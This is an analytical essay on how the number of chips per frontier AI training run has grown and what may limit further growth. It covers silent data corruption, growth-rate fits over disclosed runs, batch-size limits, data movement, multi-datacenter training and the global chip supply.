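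During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps because it suspected silent data corruption, and 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about one step in 6,700. This counts only the errors that Google's checks can detect, so the true rate may be higher. For the earlier Gemini models, Google had expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

Google has since built checks into its chips. Ironwood can test its main arithmetic units while in service, and it repeats a random sample of other operations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that these repeats do not slow training and have found defective chips that every other test had missed.

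Software can limit the damage on chips without such checks. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that watches for suspicious parameter updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. The method worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in the part of attention that decides which tokens to draw on were especially likely to do lasting harm. Protecting the most vulnerable calculations slowed training by 1.7% to 6.8% on models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The upper figure exceeds the 3% to 5% of time that Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost to all interruptions.

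## How fast the number has grown

Despite these failures, developers have kept using more chips per run. The average growth factor per year is

*g* = (*N*₂/*N*₁)^(1/*t*)

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the chip counts at the start and end and *t* is the number of years between them. The time the count takes to double is log 2/log *g* years.

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest on September 30, 2012, and Axios reported the debut of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 13.93 years later. The chip count rose 50,000-fold over that period, an average growth factor of 2.17 per year (50,000^(1/13.93)), so it doubled about every 10.7 months. This growth rate is a minimum because OpenAI gave only a lower limit for Astra, but the exact count has little effect on the rate over such a long period. If Astra used 120,000 GPUs, the yearly factor would be 2.20.

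### How much the endpoints matter

Other pairs of runs give very different rates. The table dates each run by its publication or release.

| Start | End | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2 | Astra, 100,000 | 13.9 | 2.17x | 11 months |
| Google's network search, 800 | Llama 3.1, 16,384 | 7.7 | 1.48x | 21 months |
| Facebook's ResNet-50, 256 | Llama 3.1, 16,384 | 7.1 | 1.79x | 14 months |
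| GPT-3, if 10,000 | Astra, 100,000 | 6.3 | 1.44x | 23 months |
| GPT-3, if 1,600 | Astra, 100,000 | 6.3 | 1.93x | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1, 16,384 | Astra, 100,000 | 2.1 | 2.35x | 10 months |

The second row is the pair that Rahman chose for Epoch AI. Its starting point is unusually high because the 800 GPUs were training separate small networks. Seven months later, Facebook used 256 GPUs to train one model. Starting from Facebook's run instead raises the rate from 1.48 to 1.79.

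The two GPT-3 rows differ only in the GPU count used for GPT-3, which is unconfirmed. If GPT-3 used 10,000 GPUs, the number of chips has since doubled about every two years, and if it used 1,600, about every year.

Growth rates over short periods are also more sensitive to the dates chosen. Moving Astra's date six months earlier, closer to when OpenAI probably trained it, while keeping Llama 3.1's release date would raise the rate between them from 2.35 to 3.1. The rate from AlexNet to Astra would rise only from 2.17 to 2.24.

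### Epoch AI's estimate for individual runs

Epoch AI found that the number of chips used to train a frontier model grew 1.69-fold a year among models released since 2018, doubling about every 16 months. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the 10 largest by training compute when it came out. To find the growth rate, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the chip count over time. If a count grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the slope gives the growth rate. Fitting the line to many runs reduces the influence of any single pair.

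Epoch AI measured the uncertainty by repeating the fit on 500 random resamples of the models. The middle 80% of the results ran from 1.50 to 1.91 times per year, or a doubling time of 13 to 21 months. The estimate predates Astra.

Epoch AI also finds, in *Data on AI Models*, that the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, while the power per GPU rises by only a few percent. Together, these imply that the number of GPUs grows about 1.9-fold a year. This rough check is not independent, because analysts often calculate a run's power from its chip count.

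Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates how much compute each frontier model's hardware could have supplied in exactly one year. Because the duration is fixed, this amount depends only on the number of chips, their speed and their utilization. It has grown 3.2-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3. Dividing by the 1.41-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found in chip speed gives 2.3-fold annual growth in the number of chips, with a range of 1.6 to 3.0. But the same page also says that computing power in frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year, which would mean the number of chips grew only 1.7-fold. The one-year calculation uses 19 models, because the other 23 in the sample had no estimate of training time.

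### Clusters instead of runs

The most detailed study of chip numbers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), covers clusters. It uses data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and fits its trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's 10 fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they opened. The number of chips grew 1.60-fold a year (90% interval 1.45 to 1.78), and the speed of each chip also grew 1.60-fold (1.49 to 1.71), so the leading systems became about 2.5 times as fast each year.

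Comparing only the largest systems at the start and end of the period gives a much lower rate than the fitted line. In January 2019, the system with the most chips among the 10 fastest was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 GPUs. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000, which works out to growth of only 1.38-fold a year. This rate is lower because Summit was far above the typical size for 2019, while the fitted line also takes the smaller systems into account.

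The growth in chips also depends on how systems are ranked. It fell to 1.46-fold when Pilz and colleagues ranked systems by their highest speed at any precision instead of by 16-bit speed. Among systems owned by companies, it was 1.82-fold (1.66 to 2.00). Company systems are the better comparison for training runs, because governments built machines like Summit for many kinds of science and had made them very large before anyone trained large language models.

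The record for runs has risen faster than the record for clusters, partly because runs started out smaller. In 2019 Summit had 54 times as many chips as Google used to train its language model T5. In early 2025 Colossus had six times as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth.

The ratio between company clusters and training runs was steadier when measured by computing power. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the largest company clusters consistently had about 10 times the computing power that the largest training runs needed. The runs' needs grew slightly faster, 3.4-fold a year compared with 3.0-fold for the clusters' computing power, but the difference was not statistically significant.

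A cluster in this dataset may also be unable to run one job on all its chips. Pilz and colleagues counted all the suitable chips on a continuous campus, even if the network was inadequate for large-scale training, because an owner can upgrade a network fairly cheaply. They did not combine campuses, although some developers have trained one model across several.

Pilz and colleagues extended the trend from Colossus and projected that the leading system in June 2026 would have 300,000 chips and the computing power of 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier already had about 700,000 chips at the end of 2025, but that their combined computing power was close to the projection, at 470,000 H100-equivalents.

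### A line through 16 disclosed runs

A new fit uses the 16 runs below. Each run trained one model, and the developer or its engineers published the chip count. The list favors runs that were large for their time. Where a source says only "more than" a number, the list uses that number.

| Run | Published | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 2 |
| Coates and colleagues' image network | June 2013 | 64 |
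| Facebook's ResNet-50 | June 2017 | 256 |
| Akiba and Suzuki's ResNet-50 | November 2017 | 1,024 |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | 512 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 512 |
| Meena | January 2020 | 1,024 |
| GShard | June 2020 | 1,024 |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1,024 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 2,240 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 4,096 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 6,144 |
| ByteDance's MegaScale model | February 2024 | 10,000 |
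| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16,384 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | 32,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100,000 |

An ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of these counts gives growth by a factor of 1.89 a year, or a doubling every 13 months. Individual runs typically differ from the line by a factor of about two. The 90% interval for the annual growth factor is 1.73 to 2.07, but it reflects only the scatter among these runs and treats them as a random sample, which they are not. The effect of the choice of runs on the growth rate should therefore be tested separately.

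| Change to the sample | Runs | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.89x | 13 months |
| Leave out AlexNet | 15 | 1.74x | 15 months |
| Add Google's 800-GPU search | 17 | 1.84x | 14 months |
| Leave out the six TPU runs | 10 | 1.88x | 13 months |
| Add four unconfirmed counts | 20 | 1.97x | 12 months |
| Keep only the largest run of each year | 10 | 1.91x | 13 months |
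| Add Nemotron-4 340B and DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 1.80x | 14 months |
| Keep only runs since 2018 | 12 | 2.06x | 12 months |

The four unconfirmed counts are 10,000 chips for GPT-3, 25,000 for GPT-4, 57,000 for Gemini Ultra and 100,000 for Grok 3. The 800-GPU search lowered the growth rate a lot when it was the earlier of two runs being compared, but it has little effect as one of 17 runs.

AlexNet affects the growth rate more than any other single run. It is more than four years older than all but one of the others, and its chip count is far below the trend line, which passes through about 10 chips in September 2012. A memory shortage on one graphics card therefore has a noticeable effect on the growth rate over 14 years.

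Epoch AI found a similar problem in its data on training compute. Its estimate of growth in frontier models' compute since 2018 was 3.3-fold a year with two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and 4.2-fold without them. Those versions had used most of their compute to simulate games.

The number of chips in the disclosed runs has grown faster since 2018 than Epoch AI's estimate of 1.69-fold a year, mainly because the two samples include different runs. Epoch AI selects models by compute, so it includes a leading model even if its developer used relatively few chips. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a leading model of June 2024, on 6,144 H100s, no more chips than Google had used for PaLM two years earlier. DeepSeek-V3 used 2,048. Adding these two models to the runs since 2018 and ending the period at the close of 2024 lowers the growth rate from 2.06-fold to 1.62-fold a year.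 This doesn't reproduce Epoch AI's sample, because DeepSeek-V3 used too little compute to be in its top 10, but it shows how much the result depends on which runs are included and when the period ends.

The number of chips used in the largest disclosed runs therefore probably grew between 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold a year over the long term. The claim that the count doubles every 10 months is based only on comparing Astra with Llama 3.1.

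### The runs that are missing

That comparison probably exaggerates recent growth, because Llama 3.1 may not have been the largest run of its time. In an early 2025 version of Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*, only five of the 15 models with the most training compute have a chip count. The counts for Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 come from the developers' technical reports. The other three are for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 3.

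Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores for several of the remaining models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even an exact compute figure would not give a chip count without the length of the training run.

The 57,000 TPUs given for Gemini Ultra would fill about 14 TPU v4 pods. That figure is part of an estimate that Epoch AI describes as based on limited evidence, including guesses about the hardware. Rahman still wrote that Gemini Ultra used more chips than Llama 3.1, so growth measured from 800 chips to Llama 3.1's 16,384 doesn't end with the largest known run. Ending at 57,000 in December 2023 instead would raise the growth factor from 1.48 to 1.83 a year.

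The same number has the opposite effect on recent growth. The table shows the rate up to Astra from each possible earlier record.

| Earlier record | Basis for its count | Growth per year to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 16,384 | Developer's report | 2.35x |
| GPT-4, 25,000 | Leak | 1.49x |
| Gemini Ultra, 57,000 | Epoch AI's speculative estimate | 1.23x |
| Grok 3, 100,000 | Size of the cluster | 1.00x |

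If Grok 3 used 100,000 GPUs in early 2025, the record had risen little or not at all by September 2026, depending on how far Astra exceeded 100,000. Developers with published counts, such as Meta, kept using more chips, but the disclosed counts are not enough to tell whether growth has sped up or slowed since 2023.

### Clusters recorded as runs

Grok 3's entry also shows how a dataset can record the size of a cluster as the number of chips used in a training run. According to *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's compute partly from the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The table lists the same 100,000 as the number of chips used in training. Dividing the compute estimate by training time and chip speed would therefore give roughly 100,000 again, because the estimate was partly based on that number.

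The entry's "Confident" label means that the figures for the model's compute, parameters and training data are accurate to within a factor of three. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are labeled "Speculative", which allows a factor of 30. Neither label applies to the chip count.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines the field as the quantity of hardware used in training and doesn't specify whether that is a peak or an average. The table gives the peak for Llama 3.1, but for a run reconstructed from compute and duration, the field would naturally hold an average.

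Planned clusters are even less suitable for extending the trend. Many of their chip counts in Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers are estimates based on electrical capacity. For example, the list gives 700,000 GPUs for a planned Microsoft and OpenAI site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI calculated from the site's planned capacity of 1.5 gigawatts and an assumed type of chip. Pilz and colleagues excluded planned systems from their fits.

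The sample also covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. For 13 of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025, it includes no system that could plausibly have been used. Missing systems don't necessarily bias a growth rate, but they do if companies become more or less secretive over time.

### When compute grows and the count does not

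Computing power can grow rapidly even when the chip count stays flat. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the fastest AI supercomputer in 2021 was China's Sunway OceanLight, with about 108,000 processors. In June 2024 it was a Meta cluster with about 25,000 H100s. The Meta cluster had less than a quarter as many chips but four times the 16-bit speed. The drop depends partly on which processors are counted, since Sunway's serve mainly as CPUs and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to include them.

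The count can also stay the same because of how manufacturers package chips. Meena, GShard and the Switch Transformer each used the number of TPUs in a full TPU v3 pod.

Chips also became faster between Llama 3.1 and Astra. If Astra's GPUs were GB200s, the computing power in use grew 3.6-fold a year, while the number of chips grew 2.35-fold a year.

Longer training also adds compute without adding chips. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Its breakdown for models since 2018 puts the growth at 1.53-fold, alongside 1.69-fold for chip count and 1.41-fold for chip speed. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the count's share of the total is

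log 1.69/(log 1.69 + log 1.41 + log 1.53) = 41%

More chips have contributed a little under half of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI puts the share at 40%, or 48% for the five largest models instead of the 10 largest. In the disclosed runs since 2018, the number of chips grew 2.06-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, that is 45% of the fivefold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020.

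## What could limit larger runs

Chip counts will keep growing as they have only if extra chips continue to speed up training and developers can get enough chips, power and network links. Batch size is the most immediate limit, because data parallelism splits each batch among the chips.

### The critical batch size

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the average gradient over all the training data. Suppose the true average for one parameter is 0.01, and gradients from single texts have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 100 texts leaves a typical error of 0.1, ten times the true value, so the step is mostly noise. With 10,000 texts, the typical error is 0.01, equal to the true value. With a million, it is 0.001, a tenth of the true value, and more texts would hardly improve the step.

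McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a measurable quantity, the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form it is

*B*₀ = (sum of the variances of all parameters' gradients)/(sum of the squares of their true averages)

In the example, *B*₀ is 1/0.01², or 10,000 texts. A step with a batch of *b* texts makes 1/(1 + *B*₀/*b*) times as much progress as a step with a perfectly accurate gradient would, or half as much when *b* equals *B*₀.

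Let *S* be the number of steps and *D* the number of texts needed to reach a given quality. *S*₀ is the fewest steps possible, with enormous batches, and *D*₀ the fewest texts possible, with tiny ones. The trade-off between them is

(*S*/*S*₀ − 1)(*D*/*D*₀ − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as *D*₀/*S*₀ and predict that it roughly equals the noise scale. In the table, the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch size, so training time is proportional to the number of steps and cost is proportional to the amount of data.

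| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Data, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5 | 1.25 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Four times | 1.25 | 5 |

Quadrupling the number of chips to reach the critical batch size makes training 2.5 times as fast but uses 1.6 times as much compute. A second quadrupling speeds up training by only another factor of 1.6, while compute rises by another factor of 2.5.

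In tests on eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. It works less well for language models. The theory assumes plain gradient descent and a training error that curves equally in all directions, and neither holds for a model trained with Adam. Merrill, Arora and colleagues therefore measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took checkpoints of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest that kept the error within 0.01 of the smaller batches' results.

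The limit on useful batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens, for both models. The noise scale underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice as the limit rose. The new run reached a slightly lower error than the original in 43% fewer steps.

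### How fast the limit rises

Larger models usually train on more data, and the critical batch size rises as both grow. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that it grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.47 when the data grows in proportion. *Power Lines* (2025) describes it as a power law in the amount of data, which fits Merrill and colleagues' finding that model size alone made little difference to it.

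The usable batch size grows much more slowly than the number of chips. A run with 10 times the compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data. If batch size scales with data to the power 0.47, the batch could be 1.7 times as large. Finishing in the same time on the same kind of chip would take 10 times as many chips, so each chip would get about a sixth as many tokens per step.

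In practice, developers have raised batch sizes faster than that. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) lists batch sizes of 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3, 67 million for Kimi K2 (a Chinese model from 2025) and up to 94.4 million for DeepSeek-V4 Pro (2026). The table divides three of the published batch sizes among larger clusters.

| Batch | Tokens per GPU, 100,000 GPUs | Tokens per GPU, 400,000 GPUs |
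|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16.8 million tokens | 168 | 42 |
| Kimi K2, 67 million | 670 | 168 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 94.4 million | 944 | 236 |

Llama 3.1's training run used a batch of 1,024 tokens per GPU. Gopher used about 1,500 per chip and PaLM about 700, so this ratio changed little while chip counts quadrupled. A run on 100,000 GPUs can match Llama 3.1's ratio with a batch of about 100 million tokens, close to what DeepSeek has used. A run on 400,000 would need about 410 million.

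Developers can still train a model with fewer tokens per GPU, but they have to divide the model more finely. In a run on 400,000 GPUs, a batch the size of DeepSeek-V4 Pro's, split into texts of 8,192 tokens, would provide one text for every 35 GPUs. To keep the pipelines as full as Llama 3.1's, a developer would have to spread each layer's work over 35 GPUs instead of eight. Those 35 GPUs would fit in a 72-GPU rack, but each would do less arithmetic between exchanges of data.

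The limit is also lower early in a run, which makes a large cluster hardest to use then, and researchers disagree about how long this lasts. Merrill and colleagues' results favor increasing the batch size early. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) recommends waiting until progress slows. In its experiments, a run that started with batches of 0.49 million tokens and ended with 7.8 million needed about a quarter of the data to reach nearly the same error as a run that used 7.8 million throughout. A batch of 0.49 million tokens split across 100,000 GPUs would give each about five tokens.

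Li and colleagues' formula suggests a gentler rise in batch size. If the learning rate stays constant for 90% of the run and then falls steadily to zero, the best batch size starts at about half its average and ends at 2.3 times its average. Using this schedule saved 6% to 15% of the compute on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Why sparse models can use larger batches

Kimi K2 and the DeepSeek models are sparse. DeepSeek-V3 activates eight of 256 experts for each token, so each expert processes about 3% of the batch. A batch of 100 million tokens would give each expert only about 3 million, so its gradient would still be noisy enough to benefit from more data.

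The attention blocks and other shared parts still process all 100 million tokens. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) gives this as one reason why the best batch size rises less than proportionally as models become sparser. Halving the share of active experts therefore less than doubles the best batch size.

A different method of updating the parameters may help the shared parts. Adam scales the change to each parameter separately. Newer methods such as Muon treat each layer's gradient as a matrix and adjust the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compared Muon and a related method, SOAP, with AdamW, the usual version of Adam, on batches of up to 100 million tokens. Muon and SOAP still trained models efficiently at batch sizes where AdamW got worse.

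In one test, Khona and colleagues trained a sparse model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. With Muon and a batch of 75 million tokens, it scored 74.0% on the knowledge test MMLU and averaged 61.9% on coding tests. With AdamW and a batch of 25 million tokens, it scored 73.4% and 62.2%. Tripling the batch did little or no harm. But their largest runs took about 5 × 10²² operations, less than a seven-hundredth of Llama 3.1's total. Their batches were also only a quarter of the size that 400,000 GPUs would need to match Llama 3.1's ratio of batch tokens to GPUs.

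### When moving data takes longer than computing

Even with a suitable batch, splitting the work among more GPUs leaves each with smaller matrices to multiply. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each operation needs twice as much data movement. Once the matrices are small enough, the GPUs spend more time waiting for data than computing.

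Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated when efficient scaling would end, which they defined as the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. A direct test would take millions of GPUs, so they built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a model across GPUs. The table gives the number of operations at which a three-month run reaches the 80% threshold.

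| Hardware | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

At the 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU that Meta reached with Llama 3.1, a three-month run at the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would need 6.4 million H100s. The 400,000 GPUs that Huang expects next, if they were GB200s with the same utilization, would complete about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, roughly a sixth of the threshold. If the model is right, data movement therefore shouldn't seriously slow the next few increases in chip count.

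Latency also limits the size of a training run, however many GPUs it uses. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the network delay. A model with 100 layers, each requiring two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, would then need at least 3.6 milliseconds per training step, so a three-month run could have at most 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that could be trained in that time would have 440 trillion parameters and take about 2 × 10³¹ operations to train.

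All these thresholds are sensitive to the assumed batch size. In the simplified version of the model, the threshold is proportional to the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch quadruples it. In the baseline, the batch grows with the sixth root of compute. If it grew with the cube root instead, as DeepSeek's researchers reported for their models, the threshold would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³. The 0.47 rule for parameters is equivalent to a power of about 0.24 in compute, which is between those two rates.

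The other assumptions, which mostly make the estimate optimistic, are that GPUs never fail, that experts always receive equal numbers of tokens, and that the chips have enough memory to avoid recomputing activations.

Larger batches have probably raised the limit since 2024. In the simplified formula, sparsity raises the limit only if the batch grows by more than the square root of the sparsity, which is 5.7 times for a model that uses one in 32 of its experts. For such a model, a 24-fold increase in batch size, from 4 million tokens to DeepSeek-V4 Pro's 94.4 million, would raise the limit about 17-fold.

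Larger racks also help, but less clearly. For H100s connected in groups of 72 instead of eight, the threshold should lie between the first and third rows of the table. Outside the rack, network speed has fallen well behind arithmetic speed. A GB200 GPU does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, but in a standard GB200 system it has the same network connection, 400 gigabits a second. The later GB300 systems doubled that speed.

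### Training at several sites

A million GB200 GPUs would draw about 2 gigawatts, more than the largest campuses now use. A developer could wait for a larger campus or, as Google has already done, spread a run over several. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 among the models trained across multiple clusters.

Nearby campuses can still train synchronously. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes three Google sites about 15 miles apart in Nebraska and Iowa and a fourth about 50 miles away. A signal takes about 0.8 milliseconds to travel 50 miles and back through fiber. Between the US coasts the round trip takes at least 43 milliseconds, which would be tolerable if it occurred only once per ten-second step.

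The volume of data is harder to handle. The gradient of a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. Two sites that exchange it within a ten-second step need a link of 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. At 5 gigabits a second, the exchange would take 53 minutes.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes such exchanges rare. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own data. The groups then average their parameter changes. If a parameter started at 1.00 and ended at 0.90 in one group and 0.94 in the other, the average change is −0.08. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo instead treats the average change as a gradient and adds momentum from earlier exchanges, which gives a much better model. All groups then continue training from the updated parameters.

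Exchanging parameters every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic to a hundredth, but the traffic still comes in large bursts. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, spreads it out by exchanging one part of the model at a time while training continues. In both versions, every group must wait for the slowest one.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes that wait by requiring updates from only a minimum number of groups. Its central program waits briefly for more if there is time, and gives extra weight to groups that have processed more tokens. The method also protects a run from hardware failures. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated runs on 2.4 million chips did useful work 86% of the time with 16 groups, compared with 40% for a single synchronous group that could continue without its failed chips and 18% for one that couldn't.

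The real demonstrations are far smaller. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At 5 gigabits a second, sending all its parameters once as 16-bit numbers would take about 38 seconds. With ten-second training steps, a trillion-parameter model on the same link could exchange its parameters only about once every 320 steps.

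The evidence on model quality is mixed. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) predicted from smaller models that DiLoCo would often do better than ordinary data parallelism. Tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed this, with less than a hundredth of the communication. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo matched conventionally trained ones on benchmarks. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that combining copies after many separate steps gives a worse update than combining gradients at every step.

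The published tests show little or no loss of quality at up to about 10 billion parameters. They do not establish whether this holds for a model a hundred times larger, where even a small loss might cost more than building a faster link.

### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the chips that generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients. They receive a copy of the model and send back text and scores. At four bytes per token, an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes up about 120 kilobytes, so a 5-gigabit link could carry about 5,000 attempts a second.

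The updated model is much larger, but developers can send it less often. Sending a trillion parameters as 8-bit numbers takes about 27 minutes at 5 gigabits a second and 80 seconds at 100. During the transfer, the chips can keep generating attempts with the old version. But developers can't delay updates indefinitely, because attempts from a version that is too old are less useful for improving the current model, much like stale gradients in asynchronous training.

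"One run" is harder to define when some chips update the model while others generate attempts. Suppose 20,000 GPUs at one site do the updating and 80,000 at three other sites generate attempts. The chip count is 100,000, because all of them work on the run at the same time. But only the 20,000 have to stay synchronized, and the operator could switch the rest to answering customers' questions for an hour without stopping the run. The count is therefore much weaker evidence about networks and synchronization than the same count for pretraining.

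### The world's supply of chips

The computing power of a training run equals the world's stock of computing power, times the developer's share of that stock, times the run's share of what the developer has. A run can grow faster than the stock only if one of those shares rises, and neither can exceed 100%.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that computing power in frontier runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and the stock of Nvidia chips 2.3-fold, so the runs' share of that stock was barely changing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives newer figures, which it describes as more tentative than its standard data. The world's stock of AI computing power, including chips from other makers, tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI's computing power grew about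 fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so its share of the world's total rose.

OpenAI had about 11% of the 16 million. If GPT-6 Astra's GPUs were GB200s, they equaled about 1.6% of the 16 million, and OpenAI could have done a run almost seven times as large by using everything it had. The stock alone therefore leaves plenty of room for larger runs.

How long that room lasts depends on how fast runs grow relative to the stock. The computing power of the largest disclosed runs grew 3.6-fold a year between Llama 3.1 and Astra. If that growth continues and the stock keeps tripling each year, the largest run's share of the stock would rise 1.2-fold a year and take more than ten years to grow sevenfold.

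The number of chips per run could grow faster once runs can't get any longer. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to last a full year by about 2029 and doubts that developers will go much beyond that. Some of its earlier work put the sensible maximum at six months. Once length stops growing, the computing power used for a frontier run would have to grow 4.8-fold a year to keep training compute growing at its recent rate. A frontier run's share of the stock would then rise 1.6-fold a year, or sevenfold in about four years.

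The companies could run out of room to increase their share of the world's computing power sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In its example, the two start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% within five.

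After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. Fourfold annual growth in computing power would require spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

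Money may also limit a single run before the network does. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, the price that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used, running 6.4 million H100s for three months would cost about $48 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on all its computing in 2026.

The number of AI chips in the world grows more slowly than their total computing power because newer chips are faster. If total computing power triples each year while chips become 1.41 times as fast, the number of chips grows about 2.1-fold a year. The number used in the largest disclosed runs has grown 1.7- to 2.1-fold a year over the long term, so it could keep growing at that rate without runs taking a larger share of the world's chips.
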